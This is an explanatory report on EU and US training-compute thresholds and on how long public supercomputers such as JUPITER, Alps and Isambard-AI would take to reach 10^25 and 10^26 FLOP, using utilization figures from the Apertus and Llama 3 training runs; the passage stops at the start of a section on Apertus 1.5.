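# How long public AI supercomputers would take to reach 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP of training compute

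## What are the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds, and what counts towards them?

A training-compute threshold is a legal limit on the amount of computation used to train an AI model, above which the developer takes on extra duties, such as notifying a regulator or publishing a report on the model. The threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York. Lawmakers had large AI companies in mind, but governments also fund supercomputers on which researchers and firms can train models, including JUPITER in Germany, Alps in Switzerland, Isambard-AI in Britain and El Capitan in the United States. How long one of these machines would take to reach either threshold depends first of all on what computation the developer has to count.

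A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. Training a model consists almost entirely of these operations. The model makes a prediction, the software measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that hold what it has learned), and the cycle repeats over trillions of words of text. FLOP is an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, is a speed. The two are easy to mix up because hardware makers write "FLOPS" for the speed and lawyers write "FLOPs" for the amount.

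In a worked example, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the peak speed of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, at 989 trillion FLOP/s. Running continuously at that speed, one H100 would take about 320 years to reach 10^25 FLOP and 3,200 years to reach 10^26. Ten thousand H100s would take about 12 days and 117 days, respectively. Real training jobs run well below peak speed, so they would take longer.

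Regulators are concerned with what a model can do, but the Commission counts operations for mostly practical reasons. Training compute combines a model's size and the quantity of its training data in one number, which developers can estimate without much trouble. Size alone would be misleading. One language model in the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters and took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, while another, six times larger, took only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, because the smaller one was trained on eleven times as much text. Developers also know the figure early, because they have to set aside chips before a big run starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. The Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for capability, and a better training method can produce a stronger model from the same number of operations.

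### The European line: 10^25

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act defines a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs to the class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total counts as having high-impact capabilities unless its provider can show otherwise.

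The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider notifying the Commission of a model that meets the 10^25 FLOP threshold may argue that the model falls short of the most advanced ones or for some other reason poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and under the guidelines the extra duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk.

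The extra duties are to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft. Above the threshold, open-source developers lose the exemptions they otherwise have. This matters for public supercomputers because open release is often one of the reasons for training a model on them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

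A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing 10^25 FLOP, or within two weeks of learning that it will. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate the total before the main run begins, because planning such a run involves allocating the compute up front. For a project on a public supercomputer, the nearest equivalent to that allocation is the award of machine time. A team that won enough chip-hours to pass 10^25 FLOP, and planned to use them on one model, might therefore have to notify the Commission before training began.

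A model that passes the threshold must meet other conditions before these rules apply, and two of them matter for public supercomputers. First, the model must be general-purpose. The Commission treats a model as probably general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A system that only models weather patterns or physical processes is not covered, however much compute it uses, and much of the AI work on scientific supercomputers is of this kind. Second, the duties apply to whoever places the model on the EU market, which means first supplying it there as part of a commercial activity, for payment or free of charge. A public body can be a provider. A university that trained a language model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and kept it in the laboratory would probably not be one. If it released the model for others to build on, whether it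 counted as a provider would depend on whether the release was part of a commercial activity, which the Commission judges case by case.

The 10^25 threshold dates from 2023, and pressure to revise it has grown with the size of training runs. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act (a legal instrument that lets it adjust details of a law) when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission could raise the number or, according to its published questions and answers, add further thresholds. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that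 experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to a change.

There is no sign that the Commission has acted since. The EU did amend the AI Act in 2026, through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated on 21 October 2026, presents that amendment as a response to missing technical standards and slow-moving national governance. The timeline lists no milestone concerning the compute threshold. Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which rounds up developments from 24 November, reports no change either, and the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published a day later, does not include the threshold among its topics. These omissions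 are weaker evidence than a statement that the figure stands, but a new threshold would have been large news for every AI company in Europe, so 10^25 is almost certainly the number in force in early December 2026. If the Commission does raise the threshold, to 3 × 10^25 for example, the same machine would take three times as long to reach it.

### The American line: 10^26

The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Before that, California legislators had used the same threshold in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that combined it with a training cost above $100 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but on 29 September 2025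 he signed its successor, SB 53, which keeps the 10^26 threshold and drops the cost test. SB 53 also calls for a public computing cluster, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

SB 53 applies to "frontier models". Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes these as general-purpose models that are trained on broad data using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, designed to produce many kinds of output, and adaptable to many different tasks. The total includes operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification.

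New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The wording that IRMI reproduces has the same threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The Act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a "frontier developer" is a person who has trained such a model.

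In both California and New York, the heavier duties depend on revenue as well as compute. They fall on "large" frontier developers, which New York now defines exactly as California does, by gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). In California, these large developers must publish a safety framework, update it every year and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, according to ZwillGen. Other duties apply to every developer above 10^26 FLOP. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the transparency report as New York's example.

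A start-up or a small institute could therefore train a model past 10^26 on a public machine and face only the lighter set. So could a university with low enough revenue, though a big research university can take in well over $500 million from tuition, grants and perhaps a hospital. According to JD Supra, an earlier form of New York's RAISE Act excluded accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research from its definition of a large developer. The amending bill on the New York State Senate website replaces that whole article with a new one that has its own section of exceptions, so the old exclusion may not carry over unchanged.

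The gap between the European and American thresholds may not last, because a 10^25 FLOP cutoff has been proposed in the United States. In late November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the proposal, saying it would burden small developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts today's leading models near 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the European threshold.

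### What goes into the total

California's definition, as Orrick summarises it, only lists the kinds of training that count. The European Commission's guidelines are much more detailed. They are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can authoritatively interpret the AI Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They are also the most usable guide to counting compute towards 10^26 FLOP.

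Under the general rule for the 10^25 FLOP threshold, a provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission also addresses particular cases and says the list of exclusions may change as technology changes.

| Computation | Does it count towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
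| Generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| The earlier training of any existing model whose weights (parameters) the developer merges in or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | Need not |
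| Exploratory research, and synthetic-data experiments that fail | Need not |
| Training a "parent" model whose outputs then teach a smaller one (distillation) | Need not |
| Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models used in reinforcement learning | Need not |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | Need not |

Developers could most easily undercount the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is text or other material that a model produces for use in training. If a team generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts towards the total, because the team needed all of them to find the ten. Compute used for an experiment doesn't count if the team discards the results entirely, because only what the researchers learned remains. The two cases can look similar in a machine's logs.

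The last row of the table matters to anyone who measures compute from hardware readings. Activations, the intermediate results of a model's calculations, take a lot of memory to store, so engineers often delete some and recalculate them when the training software needs them. The repeated operations need not go into the total, so a supercomputer can perform noticeably more arithmetic than its user has to report. The guidelines have no entry for unsaved work lost in a crash. Under the general rule, it seems this wouldn't count either, because it contributes nothing to the finished model.

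Under the rule on existing weights, a public laboratory that took an open model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and trained it for another 2 × 10^24 would have a model above the 10^25 threshold, even though its own run was far smaller. For ordinary fine-tuning, however, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the Commission's FAQ. A third is 3 × 10^24 FLOP in this case, so the laboratory would not become a provider.

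All operations count equally, whatever their precision, so multiplying two 8-bit numbers adds as much to the total as multiplying two 16-bit numbers. A chip can store a number in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Using fewer bits reduces accuracy, but most AI chips then perform more operations per second, so the choice of format affects how soon a training run reaches a threshold. The American definitions explicitly include integer operations, meaning arithmetic on whole numbers.

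### The 30% margin

Providers may estimate their total compute from the number of chips used and the hours they ran, or from the model's design and the amount of data. The Commission accepts either estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and it expects the provider to document the assumptions and uncertainties.

A 30% error matters when a training run is close to the threshold. If a team estimates its run at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. The model could therefore be 17% over the 10^25 threshold even though the team's estimate was acceptable. The whole range is below 10^25 only if the estimate is below about 7.7 × 10^24, and above it only if the estimate is above about 1.43 × 10^25.

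The margin allows for honest error and does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. A team whose initial estimate is 9 × 10^24 does not have to notify the Commission on that basis alone, but it must keep tracking its actual and expected compute during and after training, and notify the Commission once it knows that the total has passed or will pass 10^25. Outsiders have few ways to check a provider's compute. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from November 2026 whose signatories complain that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations and want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute. Public supercomputers are a partial exception, because the operator records how many chips each project used and for how long.

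The same margin makes the date of reaching a threshold uncertain. If a team calculates that its run will reach 10^25 FLOP on day 100, but its estimate of the machine's useful speed is off by up to the amount the Commission allows, the run will reach the threshold between day 77 and day 143.

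## How is the time to reach a threshold calculated?

The length of a training run depends on how much computation the model needs and how quickly the machine gets through it. The European Commission gives a formula for the amount of computation, meant for providers who estimate it from hardware records, and rearranging that formula gives the time. It multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

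C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of chips, and L is how long they run, in seconds. H is the peak performance of one chip in FLOP/s, the speed it could reach in theory. U is utilization, the share of that peak that the job actually achieves, averaged over the run. Dividing both sides by everything except L gives the time:

L = C / (N × H × U)

The denominator is the useful speed of the whole machine, so the calculation is like dividing distance by speed to get travel time.

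If the number of chips changes during the run, the Commission applies the formula to each period separately and adds up the results. Suppose a team uses 4,000 Nvidia H100s for 30 days and then 8,000 for another 30, at 32% utilization throughout. The total is 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just short of the European threshold. One more day on 8,000 chips would exceed it.

### Utilization and the three cases

U is the easiest of the four quantities to get wrong. Engineers usually measure it as model FLOP utilization, which is the number of operations the training calculation strictly requires divided by the number the chips could have done at peak in the same time. This measure leaves out recomputed activations, which the Commission also lets providers ignore. Monitoring software often reports "GPU utilization", which is instead the share of time in which the chip was doing anything at all. A chip that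 spends much of each second waiting for data can show 95% GPU utilization while doing a third of the arithmetic it is capable of. Using that 95% in the formula would give a time about three times too short.

Utilization differs between teams and machines, so the estimates here use 40% of peak as the high case, 32% as the middle case and 21% as the low case. These values are based on measured training runs, which the next section covers. They apply only while a job is running, so stoppages add to the total time. The Commission assumes a more optimistic 50% in its own examples.

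### A worked example

This example uses 10,000 H100-class chips, each with a peak of 989 teraFLOP/s (trillion FLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic, the long-standing standard for training. The class includes the GPU in Nvidia's GH200, a combined CPU and GPU used in JUPITER, Alps and Isambard-AI, so the per-chip figures also apply to those machines.

In the middle case, one chip performs 989 × 0.32, or about 316, trillion useful operations per second. Ten thousand chips perform 3.16 × 10^18 operations per second. Dividing 10^25 FLOP by that speed gives 3.16 million seconds, or just under 37 days. This is about three times the 12 days needed at peak speed. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in the middle case takes ten times as long, or 366 days.

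Doubling the number of chips halves the time only if U stays the same. U tends to fall as a job spreads over more chips, because the chips spend more of their time exchanging data.

N and L appear only as a product, which is the total chip time, so the chip time needed to reach a threshold can also be calculated without choosing a number of chips. Public computing centres usually grant chip time in GPU-hours (one accelerator reserved for one hour). At peak, an H100-class chip does 3.56 × 10^18 operations in an hour. The number of GPU-hours needed is the threshold divided by the product of that figure and the utilization.

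| H100-class chips | High case (40%) | Middle case (32%) | Low case (21%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful speed per chip, teraFLOP/s | 396 | 316 | 208 |
| GPU-hours for 10^25 FLOP | 7.0 million | 8.8 million | 13.4 million |
| GPU-hours for 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | 88 million | 134 million |
| Chips to reach 10^25 in 90 days | 3,300 | 4,100 | 6,200 |
| Chips to reach 10^26 in 90 days | 33,000 | 41,000 | 62,000 |

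Some centres count node-hours instead of GPU-hours. A node is one server. On JUPITER and Isambard-AI, each node holds four GH200 chips, so 8.8 million GPU-hours would be 2.2 million node-hours. Mixing up the two units causes a fourfold error, which is larger than the gap between the high and low cases.

Ninety days is a plausible length for one large training run. In the middle case, reaching 10^25 FLOP in that time would require about a sixth of JUPITER, and reaching 10^26 FLOP would require 1.7 machines of JUPITER's size.

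### Why headline speeds mislead

The peak speed H must be for the numerical precision that the training run uses, but supercomputer operators seldom advertise the 16-bit figure. JUPITER is better known for two other figures, and the time calculated from one is forty times the time calculated from the other.

One measure of a supercomputer's speed is its score on Linpack, a benchmark in which the machine solves a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. TOP500 (2026), the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers by this score, put JUPITER at 1 exaFLOP/s (10^18 FLOP/s) in June. The top ten systems were the same in the November edition. Dividing 10^25 FLOP by that speed gives 116 days.

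That is far too long. Many scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps, but training tolerates much coarser arithmetic, and the chips are much faster at it. Nvidia's data sheet for the GH200 lists 67 teraFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic and 990 in 16-bit, almost fifteen times as much. (The 990 and the Commission's 989 are the same number, rounded differently.)

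The other well-known number is JUPITER's "AI performance". *Building JUPITER* (Herten, Badwaik and Bode, 2025), a slide deck from the Jülich centre that runs the machine, gives it as more than 40 exaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. Dividing 10^25 FLOP by 40 exaFLOP/s gives 2.9 days, which is far too short because the figure is a theoretical peak for 8-bit rather than 16-bit arithmetic, with no allowance for utilization.

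The calculation here starts from the number of chips. According to Herten and colleagues, JUPITER has 5,884 nodes with four GH200s each, or 23,536 chips. At 989 teraFLOP/s per chip, the machine's 16-bit peak is 23.3 exaFLOP/s. At 32% of that peak, or 7.4 exaFLOP/s, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 15.5 days.

| Speed used for JUPITER | ExaFLOP/s | Days to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Linpack score, 64-bit | 1 | 116 |
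| 16-bit peak at 32% utilization | 7.4 | 15.5 |
| 16-bit peak | 23.3 | 5.0 |
| 8-bit peak, as Jülich gives it | 40 | 2.9 |
| 8-bit peak with sparsity | 80 | 1.4 |

The last row comes from *JUPITER* (2025), a press release from EuroHPC JU, the EU body that owns the machine. It lists the AI performance of the same hardware as "up to 80 ExaFLOP/s". This figure is higher because it assumes sparsity. If enough of a network's weights are zero, in a regular pattern, the chip can skip multiplications involving them, which Nvidia says doubles the standard rate. The weights of a model in training don't normally fit that pattern, so an ordinary run can't use the extra speed. ParTec, one of JUPITER's suppliers, quotes more than 90 exaFLOP/s, close to what 23,536 chips would reach at the full sparse peak.

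The doubled figures are easy to copy by accident. Nvidia's product page for the H100 lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic, with only an asterisk to mark the sparsity. Using that number for H would halve all the times calculated in this section.

Sparsity also distorts comparisons between machines. *Isambard-AI*, by McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, reports over 21 exaFLOP/s of 8-bit performance for the British system's 5,448 GH200 chips and doesn't mention sparsity. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* repeats the figure as "AI performance". Dividing 21 exaFLOP/s by 5,448 gives about 3,850 teraFLOP/s per chip. Nvidia's data sheet lists the GH200's 8-bit peak as 1,979 teraFLOP/s without sparsity and 3,958 with it, so the 21 exaFLOP/s figure almost certainly assumes sparsity.

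Bristol's slides support this reading. Gilham's *Going fast* gives 10.4 exaFLOP/s (10.4 million trillion operations per second) for the 5,280 chips installed in the second phase. That is 1,970 teraFLOP/s per chip, the figure without sparsity. Another slide in the same deck lists about 16,000 teraFLOP/s for a node of four chips, or about 4,000 per chip, the figure with sparsity.

JUPITER has 4.3 times as many chips as Isambard-AI, of the same type, so its peak is 4.3 times as high. Comparing Isambard-AI's headline figure of 21 exaFLOP/s with Jülich's figure of 40 would suggest that JUPITER is only about twice as fast. At 21 exaFLOP/s, Isambard-AI would reach 10^25 FLOP in 5.5 days, compared with about 67 days in the middle case.

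The HPL-MxP benchmark, a version of Linpack that allows lower precision, isn't a better guide, for reasons Lockwood explains in *HPL-MxP*. The machine does most of the work in low precision and then briefly corrects the answer, but the score is based on the number of operations that ordinary 64-bit Linpack would have needed. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic therefore roughly doubles the score for the same problem solved to the same accuracy. The organisers now require at least 16 bits. Even so, the benchmark mainly measures how fast the chips can multiply large matrices, which is closer to their peak speed than to the speed of a training run.

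A Linpack ranking predicts AI speed poorly. LineShine, the Chinese system at the top of the TOP500, has no GPUs, and its mixed-precision score is only 3.6 times its Linpack score. JUPITER's 16-bit peak is 23 times its Linpack score. The gap is wide enough to matter, even though the comparison is rough because it sets LineShine's benchmark result against JUPITER's theoretical maximum.

High Linpack efficiency does not mean that 32% or 40% is pessimistic for training. JUPITER's score is about 82% of the 64-bit peak that TOP500 lists for it, but Linpack consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, which suit the hardware unusually well. Training also involves many smaller operations that leave the chips waiting for memory, and the chips must repeatedly combine their results over the network.

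### What a threshold's worth of compute buys

Nothing so far depends on the model. The Commission's other method starts from its design, and for large language models of the ordinary "dense" kind it reduces to a short approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words that make up the training text. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The approximation leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another, so it underestimates the compute for models that train on very long passages.

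D includes repeated data. One language model in the Commission's examples trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, which the Commission counts as about 10 trillion tokens.

"Dense" means that every parameter takes part in processing every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For those, P should be the number of parameters used per token. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. The formula then gives 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the European threshold. Counting all the parameters would give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and wrongly put the model above both the European and American thresholds.

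A given amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of text. The usual starting point is 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that goes back to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022). They trained over 400 models with up to around 16 billion parameters to find the model size and amount of text that give the best text prediction for a fixed amount of compute. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. They then tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, which had used the same compute to train four times as many parameters on about a quarter of the text.

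If D is 20 × P, then C is 120 × P², and P is the square root of C / 120. For 10^25 FLOP, that gives about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens. For 10^26 FLOP, it gives about 910 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. Ten times the compute allows a model only about three times larger, because the training text has to grow as well.

These sizes are rough. One of the three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues tried favours smaller models as budgets grow, and extending its results to 10^25 FLOP gives about 150 billion parameters. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a best ratio of only 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two collections of web text, which would imply 370 to 410 billion parameters. Both figures are long extrapolations from much smaller experiments. The choice of size affects what kind of model a team would build, but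 the time to reach the threshold depends only on the total compute.

Developers often choose a smaller model and train it for much longer, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 1,900 per parameter. That took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, a fourteenth of the European threshold. Training a model with 70 billion parameters would take about 24 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, or 340 per parameter, and about 240 trillion to reach 10^26. For a public laboratory that wants to release a model other institutions can afford to run, a shortage of good text may therefore be as much of an obstacle to reaching 10^26 as a shortage of chips.

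Because the two formulas describe the same run, a team can combine them to measure its utilization:

U = 6 × P × (tokens per second) / (N × H)

With 70 billion parameters and 32% utilization, each H100-class chip processes about 750 tokens per second. Ten thousand chips would process the 24 trillion tokens in just under 37 days, the same answer as before. Training software normally logs tokens per second, so the team can check its estimate within hours of starting. If the team measured 500 tokens per second per chip, utilization would be 21%, and the run would take about 55 days.

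## How fast do real training runs go on public supercomputers?

The best-documented large training run on a public supercomputer produced Apertus, a Swiss language model with 70 billion parameters. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) trained it in 2025 on Alps, which has the same GH200 chips as JUPITER and Isambard-AI, and published the code, the data and an account of what went wrong. The run used about two-thirds of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Two of the three utilization cases, 32% and 21% of peak, come from Apertus, and the high case of 40% comes from Meta.

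### Where the three cases come from

*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training the model on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. This figure comes from counting the operations in each layer of the network. The shortcut 6 × P × D would give 6.3 × 10^24. Most of the difference comes from attention, the part of the calculation that relates tokens to one another.

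The main run used around 6 million GPU-hours. Dividing the total training compute by that figure gives 1.12 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour, or 312 teraFLOP/s per chip. The GH200's 16-bit peak is 989 teraFLOP/s, so utilization was 32%, which is the middle case. The 6 million hours exclude failures, downtime, model loading and time lost to early performance problems, so the 32% applies only while the job is running normally.

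The team also measured speed directly, and the two figures match. In a run on 4,096 GPUs, each GPU processed 723 tokens per second. Each token took about 4.5 × 10^11 FLOP, so each GPU ran at 325 teraFLOP/s, or 33% of peak. At that rate, 4,096 GPUs would process 15 trillion tokens in just under 59 days.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that, once the production set-up is in place, training would realistically take about 90 days rather than 59 on 4,096 GPUs, including overheads. About a third of the 90 days would go on something other than full-speed training. The run would use 8.8 million GPU-hours and average 212 teraFLOP/s per chip, or 21% of peak, which is the low case.

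The low case is therefore a calendar utilization, which is the useful work as a share of what the reserved chips could have done over the whole period, including time lost to stoppages. Because the low case already accounts for stoppages, they only need to be added to the high and middle cases.

The 90 days are a forecast for a repeat run, and the original was probably somewhat more efficient. The original started on 2,048 GPUs and moved to 4,096 after 4.4 trillion tokens. At a constant 723 tokens per second per GPU, the first part would have taken 34 days and the rest 41, for a total of about 76 (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) says the actual production run took roughly three months. If that means 90 days, calendar utilization was about 28%. That figure is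 too imprecise to base a case on, but it suggests that 21% is cautious for a well-prepared team.

The high case comes from Meta's 2024 report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 H100s and measured utilization of 38% to 43%, depending on how it divided the work among the chips. The average over the whole project was lower, at about 35% of peak, based on Meta's totals of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and 30.84 million GPU-hours. A large commercial team therefore reached about 40% on a purpose-built cluster while the job was going well, which is close to a ceiling for a public centre running a model of this size.

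### What slowed Apertus down

Even a healthy job got only a third of the chips' theoretical speed, and some of the remaining two-thirds was unattainable. Coles and colleagues, most of them CSCS engineers, found that power usually limits a GH200 when it trains a language model. By default, much of that power goes to the chip's memory. They turned on an Nvidia setting called vBoost, which slows the memory and speeds up the cores that do the arithmetic, and the job processed more tokens per second for the same power.

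Storage caused much of the variation in speed during the early runs. The training text filled 63 terabytes, in about 2,800 files, on a file system that other users of Alps were reading and writing at the same time. When their jobs used it heavily, the training job had to wait for data. The engineers made the speed much steadier by moving the text to flash storage, which handles many small reads well, and sending checkpoints (saved copies of the model's state) to hard disks. The problem came back when the team trained a smaller Apertus with 8 billion parameters. That model processes almost ten times as much text per second on each chip, so it put more load on the storage even though it ran on fewer nodes.

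Other faults were in the software between the training program and the chips. One feature of the Nvidia driver was supposed to move frequently used data into GPU memory, but it overloaded some processor cores with interrupts, so CSCS disabled it until a corrected driver was available. A bug in the Linux kernel crashed nodes during long jobs. Linux developers had published a fix in 2022, but the latest kernel that CSCS had validated for Alps still contained the bug.

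A third problem came from the GH200's design, in which the CPU and GPU share one memory system. Linux sometimes filled the GPU's part with copies of recently read files and failed to clear them, so training jobs ran out of memory unpredictably. CSCS began clearing the copies before each job and excluding any node with less than 90% of its GPU memory available, but the copies could still build up during a long run.

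The network also slowed training. The chips combine their results at every training step, so a delay anywhere holds up all of them. Certain control messages got stuck when the network was congested, because Alps's communication software sent them in the same traffic class as ordinary data. Incompatible versions of two communication libraries made speeds erratic and restarts slow. The training program also sent many small messages, each with its own fixed delay, until the engineers bundled them into larger ones.

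Some jobs never started because an Nvidia library that compiles code for the GPU crashed at random, which made a failed start almost certain at large scale. Big jobs are generally prone to this problem because one failed process can stop thousands of working ones. Coles and colleagues give another example from later work on reinforcement learning, where two programs on the same node sometimes picked the same network port. The probability was about 0.6% at small scale, but on 256 nodes the chance of it happening somewhere was 78%.

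Hardware failed every few hours during the main run, so the training program saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full speed on 4,096 GPUs. It saved in the background, which slowed training only slightly. A crash loses half the interval on average, or 12 minutes, so a crash every four hours would waste 5% of the time. The rest of the overhead in the 90-day estimate presumably comes from restarting jobs, maintenance, waiting for nodes and periods of slow running. During the campaign, a storm also interrupted the supply of lake water that cools the machine.

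Coles and colleagues graph the throughput, in tokens per second, of the 70-billion-parameter run on 2,048 GPUs before and after the repairs. Before them, throughput swings widely and the job restarts often. Afterwards, it is nearly flat, with small regular dips for checkpoints and the program's memory clean-up. They don't give an average for either period, so the gain can't be expressed as a percentage. The figure of 723 tokens per second per GPU is for the repaired system. A centre attempting its first large run should expect some weeks or months at lower speeds before reaching that rate.

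### Would a whole machine run at the same rate?

Apertus was trained on 4,096 GPUs, which is 38% of the GH200 chips in Alps and would be 17% of those in JUPITER. Applying the 32% rate to a whole machine assumes that each chip would run as efficiently in a job several times larger.

In a strong-scaling test, Hernández-Cano and colleagues increased the number of GPUs from 32 to 4,096 while keeping the batch (the amount of text the model processes between two updates of its parameters) at 16.8 million tokens. With 4,096 GPUs, each one worked at 80% of its speed in the 32-GPU job. Dividing 723 tokens per second by 0.8 suggests that each GPU in the smaller job would have processed about 900 tokens per second, or 41% of peak. The Apertus software could thus reach the high case on a few dozen chips.

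Spreading the same batch over a whole machine would reduce efficiency further. The smallest job that could hold the model used 32 GPUs. If every copy of the model occupies 32 GPUs, then 4,096 GPUs hold 128 copies, and each copy gets 32 sequences of text per step. All of JUPITER would hold 735 copies, and each would get fewer than six sequences.

That matters because each copy works like an assembly line, in which groups of chips hold successive layers of the model and pass the sequences along. The last group is idle while the line fills up, and the first is idle while it empties. With eight groups and the simplest schedule, the ratio of idle time to working time is 7 divided by the number of sequences, which is 22% for 32 sequences and about 125% for JUPITER's five or six. Better schedules, including the one used for Apertus, reduce the idle time considerably, but it still grows as the number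 of sequences falls.

A team can avoid this by enlarging the batch. When the Apertus team doubled its GPUs from 2,048 to 4,096, it also doubled the batch from 8.4 to 16.8 million tokens, and the speed per GPU hardly changed. Beyond some size, though, the model learns less per token as the batch grows. A team that used all of JUPITER this way could reach 10^25 FLOP on schedule, and so cross the threshold, but end up with a weaker model than that much compute would normally produce. A larger model also helps maintain the speed per GPU, because the chips do more arithmetic between data exchanges, and a run aiming for 10^25 FLOP would probably use a larger model than Apertus.

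Meta's utilization fell only from 43% to 41% when it went from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs and kept the batch at 16 million tokens. The larger cluster had 70% as many chips as JUPITER.

More chips also mean more frequent failures. Suppose "every few hours" on Alps means every four hours with 4,096 GPUs, and failures rise in proportion to the number of chips. A job on all of Alps's GH200s would then fail about every 90 minutes, and one on all of JUPITER about every 42 minutes. If each restart took 15 minutes, the JUPITER job would lose about a third of its time to restarts alone.

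That needn't happen, since failure rates vary widely between clusters. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or one every three hours, yet kept the job productive more than 90% of the time. Its failure rate per chip was perhaps a quarter to a third of the rate at Alps, and it automated nearly all of its restarts. A public centre would need similar reliability for a whole-machine run to get close to 32% over calendar time. CSCS improved its own reliability only after months of work with Nvidia and HPE, the company that built Alps.

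### Apertus 1.5 and the distance to 10^25

The Swiss team has since trained the same model further. Apertus came out on 2 September 2025 and version 1.5 on 24 July 2026, according to Hack Apertus, a series of hackathons built around the model. Version 1.5 can interpret images and audio and handle much longer documents. Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, describes it in EPFL's announcement, *Apertus 1.5*, as an extension of the first release rather than an entirely new model.

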